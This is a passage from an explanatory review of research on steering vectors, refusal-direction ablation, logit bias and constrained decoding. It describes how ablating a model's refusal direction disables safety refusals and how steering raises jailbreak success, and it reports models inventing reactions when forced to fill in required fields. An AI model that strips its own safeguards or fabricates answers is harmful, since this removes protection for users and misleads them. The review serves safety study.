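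Some of the damage may come from changing the activations at all, regardless of direction. *The Rogue Scalpel* (ICLR 2026 version) reports that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Steering with harmless SAE features had a comparable effect. In Ong's study, random directions barely changed the scores, but that check was small and the prompts included no jailbreaks.

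### When steering strengthens refusals

Steering can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) audited contrastive activation addition in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors that targeted traits such as openness, flattery and awareness of being an AI. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. Vectors for flattery and openness generally made models easier to jailbreak, but a vector for coordinating with other AIs made them harder to jailbreak.

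The audit attributes these differences to overlap with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the vector's effect on jailbreak success. Jailbreaks succeeded less often with vectors that pointed toward refusal and more often with vectors that pointed away from it. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which pointed toward refusal, also made models refuse many more harmless requests, so a drop in jailbreak success isn't necessarily an improvement.

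These strong correlations come from the type of jailbreak that showed the clearest effect, and the reported statistics imply only about ten vectors per model. Ong and colleagues found almost no such relationship when they checked 26 vectors in Gemma-3-4B, where overlap with the refusal direction correlated with the change in refusals at only 0.01 to 0.24. They measured responses to ordinary and borderline requests instead of jailbreaks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Model size may also matter, because the audit found no relationship in its smallest model, with 3 billion parameters.

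To test whether the overlap causes the effect, the audit also subtracted it from each vector, as in the example with cheerfulness and agreement. This reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only 11% to 25%. So overlap with the refusal direction predicts the change well in some models but accounts for a small part of it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may recreate the subtracted part.

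### Can developers remove the safety cost?

In August 2026, two of the researchers behind the audit proposed a better remedy in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). They argue that the part of a vector that weakens safety is largely separate from the part that produces the target effect. They use gradient descent to search for the direction whose removal best restores refusals, rather than assuming that the harmful part lies along the known refusal direction. The search requires the steered model to keep behaving much as it did with the original vector and to refuse no more harmless requests than the unsteered model.

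They tested the method on three models, using vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and awareness of being an AI. The table shows the average success rate of harmful requests across the three vectors and seven test conditions, six with different types of jailbreak and one with none.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
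| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept on average 88% of the target effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly over 100% in the other two models. They also worked against three types of jailbreak that the search had not used. Refusals of harmless but suspicious requests rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. These results are strong evidence that developers don't have to accept the full loss of safety from a steering vector.

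It is weaker evidence that the vector contains a distinct harmful part. Subtracting a component is mathematically the same as adding its opposite, so the search may be adding a push toward refusal instead of removing something harmful. The Qwen results suggest it does some of this, because the corrected vectors made both models harder to jailbreak than they were without steering, while removing a harmful part would only return them to their unsteered level. The search also depends on its two limits. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for one vector in Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the target effect reversed. They describe the harmful part as "tightly entangled" with the steering effect and appropriate refusals.

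Their Llama results also show that overlap with a single direction can't be the whole explanation. If it were, reversing a vector would reverse its effect on safety. Yet the success rate of one type of jailbreak rose 30 points when they added the original vectors and 24 points when they subtracted them. The earlier audit would have missed most of this because it measured the difference between the two ends of the range, which here is only 6 points. The pattern looks more like the damage from random vectors, and the learned correction removed nearly all of it.

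It's unclear how widely the method applies, because the main experiments used the three behaviors that were easiest to steer and models with at most 14 billion parameters. In the largest model, the corrected vectors kept only about 75% of the target effect when used to promote a behavior instead of suppressing it. The search also protects only refusals and the target effect, so a vector that passes its safety tests can still change initiative, political views or most of the other behaviors that Siu's and Ong's groups measured.

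## What else changes when a model's refusal direction is removed?

Some developers deliberately weaken refusals. A criminal court, for example, may need translations of testimony that a model would normally refuse to translate. Refusal-direction ablation is popular for this because it has a reputation for precision. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues wrote that it "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities". Later studies mostly support that claim for standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with some large exceptions. The claim is less accurate for truthfulness scores, and edited models can also make different decisions on tasks unrelated to refusal.

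The original evidence that little else changes was fairly strong. In the largest model of each of five families, scores for general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and school mathematics (GSM8K) changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Preliminary experiments suggested that the edit didn't change the model's personality in conversation. But Arditi and colleagues cautioned that they didn't know what the direction represents, and that it might be something like harm or danger. If so, deleting it could affect any decision that involves risk.

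### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Fafuła's experiment with 60 Warsaw stocks tests this possibility, because the ordinary models never refused the task. It used ordinary and abliterated versions of one Gemma and one Qwen model. Playing a fund's research director, each model read analysts' reports and a debate about a stock, bet on a rise or a fall, stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and wrote a one-sentence "confession" arguing against its own decision. The 60 stocks, 18 weeks and five repetitions gave 5,400 decisions per model. Weekly stock movements are close to a coin flip, so a steady difference between two versions of a model reflects inclination rather than skill.

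| Effect of the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Length of confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

The added optimism appeared for both large and mid-sized companies, and in weeks when the market fell as well as when it rose. Both versions of each model received the same evidence, so a rising market can't explain the difference. The edit didn't make either model better at investing. The altered Gemma did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as expected from betting on rises more often.

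Stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average fell only slightly, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. The decisions stayed equally stable, with repeated runs agreeing 91% to 95% of the time in all four models. The altered Gemma's stated confidence is therefore a misleading guide to how firmly it holds a view.

Fafuła argues that the edit did more than let the models speak freely, because the task gave them nothing to hold back and because freer speech should have raised confidence in both families. The first argument is stronger, because Gemma's average moved so little. More seriously, the study didn't delete a random direction as a control. One outside developer also made both altered models, using a procedure that isn't fully public. The results therefore show that these altered models decide differently from their originals,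 but not that the refusal direction itself encodes caution. The experiment also used only one role, one language (Polish) and one mostly rising market, and the optimism could be part of a more general positivity.

### Failed predictions and software errors

Fafuła preregistered three predictions, recording them before collecting the data so that the results couldn't influence them. The prediction that the altered models would be more optimistic held. Another was that they would make fewer decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but such decisions made up at most 0.2% of the total in every model, too few for a meaningful test. Fafuła chose the 0.60 cutoff after looking at the data, and with that cutoff the altered Gemma made more low-confidence decisions, contrary to the prediction.

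The remaining prediction was that the altered models would express less doubt in their confessions. Testing it required a list of doubt words fixed in advance, but Fafuła drew up the list only after the run, and the result depends on which words it includes. If words such as "although" count as doubt, the altered Gemma expressed more doubt than the original, while the altered Qwen still expressed less. So optimism is the only effect in the table supported by a confirmed prediction.

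Two software errors could have produced false findings. In a pilot study, different programs had compressed the ordinary and the altered model to lower numerical precision. The edit seemed to remove doubt in the pilot, but with uncompressed models, the altered Gemma's stated confidence was slightly lower than the original's. The altered Gemma also had an outdated chat template, which Fafuła found by comparing the number of tokens each model received.

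Other studies of altered models face the same risk whenever they compare a downloaded model with its official original. Unless researchers check the files and the exact text each model receives, they may be measuring the effects of compression or formatting instead of the edit. Fafuła calls such errors the rule in this kind of research, which is a broad claim to base on two cases in one project. But the check takes little effort, and researchers who edit their own copy of a model avoid much of the problem.

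### How much ability does the edit cost?

Several later studies measured ability before and after the edit. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, edited Llama-3.3-70B to translate and summarize Swiss criminal rulings. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, edited two smaller models and ran a wide range of tests. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tests six models on MMLU, and *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) uses a shortened TruthfulQA. The table gives score changes in points.

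| Study | Models | Knowledge and reasoning | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Largest of five families | −1.4 to +1.5 | −3.5 to −1.0 |
| Wuhrmann and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.7 to +0.5 | −7.1 |
| Kabir and Tiganj | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | −1.8 to +1.7 | −2.7 and −4.2 |
| *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* | Six models, 8 to 32 billion parameters | −2.1 to +0.7 | – |
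| *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* | Four small models | – | −9.6 to −0.5 |

For the court, the edit cut refusals from 6.8% to zero and lowered translation quality by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. But it also raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a set of such requests, from 14.5% to 55.5%. Wuhrmann and colleagues had tuned the edit on refused court prompts, so even an edit aimed at one legitimate task removed much of the model's protection on others.

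Other studies found much larger losses of ability. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports changes on GSM8K ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the version of the edit. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports an average relative loss of 12.3% on general benchmarks for an altered Gemma 3 12B. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), models that reason at length before answering typically lost 5% to 30% of their scores on difficult reasoning tests.

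### Why the results differ

Relative losses look bigger than losses in points (a fall from 50 to 44 is six points, or 12%), but that explains only a little of the gap. The choice of model doesn't fully explain the gap either. Gemma 3 12B is also one of the six models in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, where its MMLU score went from 71.2 to 71.3. The same original model can evidently score no worse on one test after one edit, yet do badly with other edits and tests.

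Edits vary in strength and in how carefully researchers choose them. Wuhrmann and colleagues also tested a different altered version of the same Llama model, and harmful requests succeeded 82.5% of the time instead of 55.5%. In several of the studies that found small losses, researchers had screened their edits to keep losses small. Arditi and colleagues, for example, selected a direction partly because removing it changed the model's other behavior very little. Their results show what a careful edit can achieve, and a typical altered model may do worse.

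The type of test probably matters too. Many multiple-choice questions require only one correct token, while a long calculation has many steps. Young attributes the losses in mathematics to small disturbances that grow from step to step. However, Kabir and Tiganj found no loss on GSM8K in either of their models. The reasoning models may have had larger losses because the researchers took the direction from the reasoning text, where it could overlap with whatever the model uses to reason. One of the three tests in that study, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by more than three percentage points.

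TruthfulQA is the only test on which nearly every study finds a loss, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows less. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) strengthened the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to 64.6 at one setting because a model can score well by declining to answer, while its general abilities got worse. Removing the direction should therefore lower the score. But some of the lost caution was useful. When Kabir and Tiganj asked about things that don't exist, the edited Qwen model answered as if they did 76% of the time, compared with 61% before the edit. The edited Llama model did so slightly less often than the original (12.5% against 16%).

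### One refusal direction or several?

Removing a model's refusal direction would have no side effects if refusal ran along a single direction that did nothing else. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, which is good evidence that refusal doesn't run along a single direction, although the 11 types it compared also share a large component. Removing a direction built from all 11 types suppressed refusals broadly, so the single direction reported in 2024 looks like a good approximation to something more complicated.

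How well removing a refusal direction works depends on the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing one direction ended refusals of harmful requests in an OLMo and a Qwen model but only reduced them from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. The edit was narrower than the one Arditi's group used, so this result alone doesn't prove that Llama has further refusal directions. In all three models, a probe could still read moral distinctions perfectly from the activations after the edit, so the edit apparently left this information in place but stopped the models from acting on it.

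Different components also seem to control different ways of refusing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing one component late in Gemma-2-9B's network cut formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of the answers were deflections, in which the model changed the subject or discussed the dangers without providing what the user wanted, and the remaining 10% were neither refusals nor deflections. Researchers who count refusals by looking only for phrases such as "I'm sorry" may therefore record deflections as compliance.

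For side effects, the important question is what else lies along the deleted direction. Suppose that a model represents declining along one axis and caution about risk along another, and that the measured refusal direction is r = (0.8, 0.6), a mixture of the two. A stock report produces the activation h = (0, 1), which contains caution but no refusal. Ablation gives

h′ = h − (h·r)r = (0, 1) − 0.6(0.8, 0.6) = (−0.48, 0.64)

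Removing a model's refusal direction also reduces its caution by more than a third, even when it would not have refused anyway. This might be why the altered models bet on rising prices more often, but nobody has measured how much the two changes overlap. Fafuła proposes measuring this and suspects that the overlap differs between Gemma and Qwen.

Side effects measured in one model may not apply to another. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse harmful requests in three ways, and found that both the training method and the architecture shaped how the model computes a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that in reasoning models, the refusal direction at the end of the prompt has little in common with the one during the reasoning. A developer who removes several directions to stop the remaining refusals also has more chances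 to remove something else.

### Would fine-tuning be cleaner?

Kabir and Tiganj compared ablation with two ways of training models not to refuse: fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its own answers comply. All three methods made the models comply with nearly every harmful request. The table shows scores on four other tests.

| Model and test | Original | Ablation | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
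|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.8 | 84.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 68.9 | 69.5 | 24.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 62.9 | 60.2 | 45.9 | 60.0 |
| Qwen, recognizing toxic text | 83.4 | 68.4 | 58.7 | 82.9 |
| Llama, mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.9 | 77.0 | 2.4 | 77.5 |
| Llama, following instructions | 60.3 | 60.9 | 23.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 55.0 | 50.8 | 41.4 | 45.0 |
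| Llama, recognizing toxic text | 84.9 | 83.0 | 43.2 | 76.0 |

Ablation was clearly less damaging than this fine-tuning, and easier to undo. Putting the original refusal direction back restored much of the refusal behavior in the edited models but had no effect in the fine-tuned models. However, the fall in mathematics from 76.9 to 2.4 suggests that this training run wrecked the model, which fine-tuning doesn't have to do. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they didn't match the methods for learning rate or number of updates, and that stopping the fine-tuning earlier would have preserved more ability but left more refusals. They also ran each method only once.

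Most legitimate users only want the model to refuse fewer harmless requests. Wang and colleagues tried to remove only the part of the refusal direction specific to those requests. Afterward, Llama-2-7B answered 66% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 15%, and complied with 5.4% of harmful ones, up from 1.6%. Its general abilities hardly changed. They did not test jailbreaks, where Goyal and Daumé later found that similar interventions did damage. On another set of harmless requests, ablation scored 85% and a training-based method scored 59%. But the 59% comes from someone else's paper, and that method trains a safety prompt instead of the model's weights.

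*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) pursues the same goal by fine-tuning models on harmless requests that contain the kinds of wording that set off refusals. It reports fewer needless refusals than fine-tuning on generic harmless examples. No study seems to have directly compared ablation with fine-tuning when both remove the same number of needless refusals. Such a comparison should also include prompting. In a sample of the Swiss court's requests, adding one sentence telling the model that it worked for the court cut refusals in half.

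## What do logit bias and constrained decoding do to an answer?

Logit bias and constrained decoding act after a model's last layer, so neither changes an activation directly. But each token they force becomes part of the text the model continues, so it can change everything that follows. Their main weakness is that they mostly ignore context. A logit bias adjusts a token's score by the same amount wherever the token might appear, and constrained decoding checks only whether the text so far could still be completed in the required format, even if the model is very unlikely to complete it that way.

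### One bias for every context

A logit bias of b multiplies a token's odds by eᵇ, which is about 148 when b = 5. A token with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and this bias raises them to about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. A token that starts at 0.01% reaches only 1.5%. Because the effect depends on the starting probability, a developer who tunes the bias on one sentence can't predict what it will do in the next.

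The effect also builds up over a long answer. If a word has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each of 100 positions, it appears in about one answer in ten. With a bias of +5, that chance rises to 13%, and the word appears about 13 times per answer (assuming earlier uses don't affect later ones).

A negative bias on a token leaves the model many other ways to express the same thing. Suppose a developer gives the token "awful" a bias of −100, which in practice bans it. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "Awful" and for "awful" with a space before it, and the model can also build the word from pieces such as "aw" and "ful". Banning the pieces as well would interfere with "awkward" and "helpful". Even a complete ban on the word leaves "terrible" available, so a restaurant review can be as harsh as before. The ban also prevents the model from using "awful" where it belongs, such as in a quotation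 from a customer.

Cohen and colleagues show with their learned vectors how much a fixed bias can achieve. When the goal is a correct answer, their analysis implies that the ideal bias for a token is

ideal bias = ln P(correct final answer | text so far, token)

plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. This probability depends on the question and on everything the model has written. A single vector can match it only if the same tokens help to the same degree at every point in every answer. That is roughly true of layout and of when to stop, but not of reasoning.

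The results fit this analysis. In Llama-3.1-8B, the learned vector raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 30.3% to 33.1%. Gains on school mathematics and on a small science test were within the margin of error. The vector mostly made digits, mathematical layout and a clear ending more likely, and made restating the question or drifting into a tutorial less likely. It could not supply a missing step in a calculation.

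Cohen's group also learned vectors that shorten answers and compared them with LoRA training. The vector cut Llama's average answer from 941 to 864 tokens and left Qwen3-4B's at 1,018. When the researchers pushed harder for short answers, the model began to stop too early and made more mistakes. LoRA cut Llama's average to 466 tokens and Qwen3-4B's to 276. It also cut Gemma-2-9B's from 316 tokens to 5.5, which is enough for a bare answer but no working. LoRA shortened answers far more, but a developer who wanted somewhat shorter explanations might prefer the vector.

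### How a mask changes the odds between answers

Unlike a logit bias, the mask in constrained decoding changes from step to step, but it treats every allowed token the same, whether most of the model's continuations from that token would fit the format or almost none would.

Suppose a form accepts only two venues for a meeting, Oslo and San Marino. For the first token, the model gives "San" a probability of 90% and "Oslo" 10%. After "San", it gives "Francisco" 99% and "Marino" 1%. Both first tokens can lead to a valid answer, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities. If the software draws "San", the mask then blocks "Francisco", leaving only "Marino".

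| Answer | No constraint | Sampling only valid answers | Step-by-step mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Oslo | 10.0% | 91.7% | 10.0% |
| San Marino | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90.0% |

Without a constraint, the model is about 11 times as likely to answer Oslo as San Marino. Sampling only valid answers preserves that ratio and gives San Marino a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 10), or about 8.3%. Masking instead makes San Marino nine times as likely as Oslo. The form receives a valid entry either way, so the problem can't be detected from the output.

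The distortion can occur even when the model has no strong preferences. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that writes five binary digits at random, under a format that allows either 00000 or any string starting with 1. Each of the 17 allowed strings should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the format then forces the remaining digits to be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

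### Feasible mass

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure how strongly a mask intervenes by the feasible mass, the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens before masking:

α(h) = Σ p(a | h), summed over the allowed tokens a

Here h is the text so far. In the example, α is 1 at the first step and 0.01 after "San". The researchers then use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a single masked step, it is

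cost = ln(1/α)

The change is zero when the model would have chosen an allowed token anyway, and 4.6 when α is 0.01. Reddy and colleagues call the sum of the changes over all steps the projection tax. In the example, the sum is 4.6 for nine answers in ten and zero for the rest, so the average is 4.1. Sampling only valid answers would give a change of ln(1/0.109), or 2.2. Each masked step makes the smallest change that satisfies the format at that step, but the total is nearly twice what the format requires.

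The same quantities determine the probability of a complete valid answer z under masking:

q(z) = p(z) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

For San Marino, this is 0.009 / 0.01, or 90%. The answers that had to be forced the most gain the most probability, which *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes as amplifying unlikely outputs.

A large projection tax doesn't always mean that the mask has distorted the choice between answers. If every valid answer must begin with a curly bracket, forcing the bracket divides all their probabilities by the same α, so their proportions don't change. The model may still do worse than it would in prose, because it has to continue from an opening it would rarely have written. In an example from Reddy's group, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put only the final answer into JSON. Under the mask it wrote 27, the value of 2x − 1. When it could work through the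 problem first, it wrote the correct answer, 14.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

The exact remedy is grammar-aligned decoding, which samples from the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to valid ones. To do this one token at a time, the software would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model then produces a valid output. In the example, that chance is 1% for "San" and 100% for "Oslo", which gives the correct 8.3% and 91.7%. The ideal logit bias makes the same kind of correction, but uses the chance of a correct output instead of a valid one. An ordinary mask replaces any chance above zero with 1.

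For a real grammar, calculating that chance would require following every possible continuation. The simplest exact alternative is to generate answers without a mask and discard the invalid ones. That takes about nine attempts per answer in the example, and far more when valid outputs are rare. Adaptive methods learn from earlier attempts which openings tend to fail, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that the original adaptive method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

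Özgü's group trained a small model to estimate the chance of a valid ending from information that the masking software already tracks, such as which brackets are open. Averaged over several grammars, the KL divergence from the exact distribution was four to five times lower than with masking, and generation took at most 25% longer. The adaptive method ran up to 20 times slower than masking and was further from the exact distribution. These figures measure faithfulness to the model's own probabilities, so a more faithful method will produce a wrong answer more often if the model assigns it a high probability.

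### Does the mask or the request do the damage?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a set format. Much of the research that followed tried to correct the mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether the mask caused the drop in accuracy. The result did not favor D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who had helped develop grammar-aligned decoding.

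Six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic, either in free form or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX.

| Condition | Correct answers | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | 61.5% | – |
| Prompt asks for a format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Mask also enforces the format | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Asking for a format lowered the score by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered the score by another 1.6. Correct answers received credit even when the format was broken. Software that rejects malformed output would therefore benefit from the mask, despite the small loss in reasoning.

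Length seems to be part of the explanation. Most formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free-form answers, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the format had changed the length most. This happened with and without the mask. The format request also made writing worse. A judge model gave lower ratings to essays and other texts that models wrote in LaTeX, even after the researchers had removed the markup.

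Reddy and colleagues found nearly the opposite on 500 competition problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The valid JSON column comes from a separate comparison, apparently with the same prompts.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asks for JSON | Prompt asks for JSON, counting only valid JSON | Mask added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
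| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

Asking for JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. Reddy's group concludes that masking causes most of the loss. But many of the correct answers without the mask were not valid JSON, and if only valid ones count, the mask made almost no difference. Without the mask, the models may often have reasoned in their usual way instead of following the requested format, which the mask prevented. Adding the mask would therefore lose a developer many usable answers only if their software can extract answers from messy text.

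This still doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, since Lee and colleagues also accepted malformed answers. The difference may come from the models and the schema, because Reddy's group used older models and required the reasoning as a list of separate steps. It may also come from scoring. Lee and colleagues found that automatic matching missed some correct mathematical answers inside markup, which exaggerated the loss, so they used a judge model instead. The average loss from a mask will remain uncertain until someone runs both sets of models with the same schema and scoring.

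### Drafting before formatting

Both groups recommend letting the model work freely and imposing the format afterward. In draft-conditioned decoding, the method from Reddy's group, a model first writes an unconstrained draft. The same model or a smaller one then reads the question and the draft and writes the final answer under the mask. With the solution already in the text, the model gives more probability to the tokens that the format requires, so the feasible mass rises and the mask changes the model's probabilities less.

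On a test of school mathematics, drafting first raised the share of correct and valid answers from 15.2% to 39.0% in the smallest model and from 86.4% to 95.2% in the largest. Across six models and four tests, the average rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. The draft also lets the model reason before it answers, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from the higher feasible mass. On the competition problems, drafting raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 47.6% to 58.6%, still well below the 76.0% it scored with a plain prompt, so some accuracy is still lost when the model puts its draft into the required form.

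In the tests by Lee and colleagues, answering first and reformatting in a second step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before giving a formatted answer improved accuracy about as often but worsened it in 11. The two-step method roughly doubles the number of tokens, so it may be too slow for some products.

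### When a constraint can only help

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking the final answer can't make it less accurate if three conditions hold. The prompt and the reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without the mask, the format must allow the correct answer, and a correct answer in the wrong format must count as wrong.

The proof follows from the formula for q(z). Every α is at most 1, so dividing by it can raise the probability of a valid answer but never lower it. In the venue example, if Oslo is the right answer, its probability is 10% with or without the mask, while exact sampling would raise it to 91.7%. The proof that constraints are harmless compares masking with no constraint, and the theory of distortion compares it with exact sampling, so the two are compatible.

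One experiment seems to contradict the proof. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. With a prompt alone, 91.5% of the entries were correct, compared with 48.0% with a mask, although every entry was valid JSON in both cases. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

If the mask had blocked only invalid entries, it would have had nothing to block, so accuracy should not have fallen. Something else must have differed between the two runs, possibly the prompt, the sampling settings or the software. Constrained decoders can exclude valid JSON because they often require a particular spacing or order of fields. They can also block tokens that span two parts of the grammar, such as a quotation mark joined to a comma. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such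 mismatches between tokens and grammar can lower accuracy significantly.

Constraints help most when they contain information about the answer. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names and allowed only four-letter answers. Such restrictions improved results by up to 17.4%, more than enforcing the format alone did. For code, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that the benefit depends on how well the constraint matches the language the developer wants. When the match was good, a model with 2 billion parameters gained more than one with 32 billion.

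The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin by promising to think step by step, accuracy on mathematics usually rose, but Qwen3.5-4B's score on a competition test fell by 6.6%. A format's field names can also influence reasoning because, as *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out, the model reads each name before filling in the value. Renaming a field can therefore change the answer even when the allowed values stay the same.

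### Forms that leave no way to decline

A mask can do much more harm when the right response is to give no answer. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed 13 models a social media post with thousands of likes and hundreds of replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked them to describe how people had reacted. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When the prompt demanded JSON with a required field for sentiment, it invented one in all 40. When the JSON format also offered "insufficient evidence" as a value, it never did.

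In another test, the models had to report on a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 always invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model could write that no quotation was available. Models are therefore most likely to invent answers in required fields with a fixed list of values.

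These results came from requests for a format, which a model can refuse. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 40 trials with the social media post, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. A mask would make that refusal impossible. Usman tested real masks on five smaller open models, which invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials. Allowing "insufficient evidence" or an empty value didn't help, because none of the models used it for the fields that mattered. But most of the models had invented reactions almost as often in prose, so the masks can't account for much of the invention.

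*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026), which is independent of *The Format Tax*, isolates the effect of a mask more clearly. It tests three small Qwen models as routers, which choose the software tool that should handle a request. The models chose from ten tools or "None", in English and Korean. For half of the requests, no tool was suitable. With a mask, the models were better at choosing the right tool than when they answered freely, but often worse at declining by answering "None". The rate of correct declining fell significantly in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and rose significantly in none.

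The models could always choose "None", so the format allowed the right answer. But a model about to explain why no tool fits often begins with a word such as "There", which the mask blocks. The choice then depends on how the model divides its remaining probability between "None" and the tools. Lee found that the loss on individual requests grew with the share of probability that the mask removed, but only when that share was above roughly 48%. This supports treating low feasible mass as a warning sign, at least when the first token decides the whole answer.

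A mask that restricts a model's words usually also determines where its answer stops, and Lee measured the two effects separately. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered how often the model correctly declined by 20 points, and restricting the words raised it by 19.5. An ordinary comparison would have shown only the net loss of half a point, which looks like no effect. Most of the recovered answers had been unreadable before, so the restriction mainly made the output readable and did little to improve the model's judgment.

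Large schemas create a milder version of the problem. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested how well models extract information from documents with and without the providers' constrained modes. With only a prompt, a model that struggled with one section could skip it and still get the rest right. The constrained modes required the model to produce the whole schema, and accuracy sometimes fell. They also rejected some complex schemas outright.

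### Training a model to follow the format

Fine-tuning can't guarantee valid output, but it can make a mask almost unnecessary. Suppose a fine-tuned model assigns a total probability of 0.999 to the tokens the format allows at each of 200 steps. Masking then raises the log-probability of a valid answer by only 0.2 nats in total. If a model without this fine-tuning gives the required opening bracket a probability of 1%, masking raises the log-probability by 4.6 nats at that token alone.

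Some commercial models already seem to work this way. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were on average slightly more accurate when asked for a format than when answering in free form. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), enforcing a schema changed the accuracy of extracted values by only −0.7 to +3.3 points in GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, although the test had just 115 items. The providers don't publish enough about their training to show whether it caused this robustness.

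Training on one format may not carry over to another. When a mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, its accuracy fell to 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same prompt. The newer model often wrote a placeholder instead of an answer, such as a promise to solve the problem with algebra. It had no such trouble with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect its training concentrated on that format.

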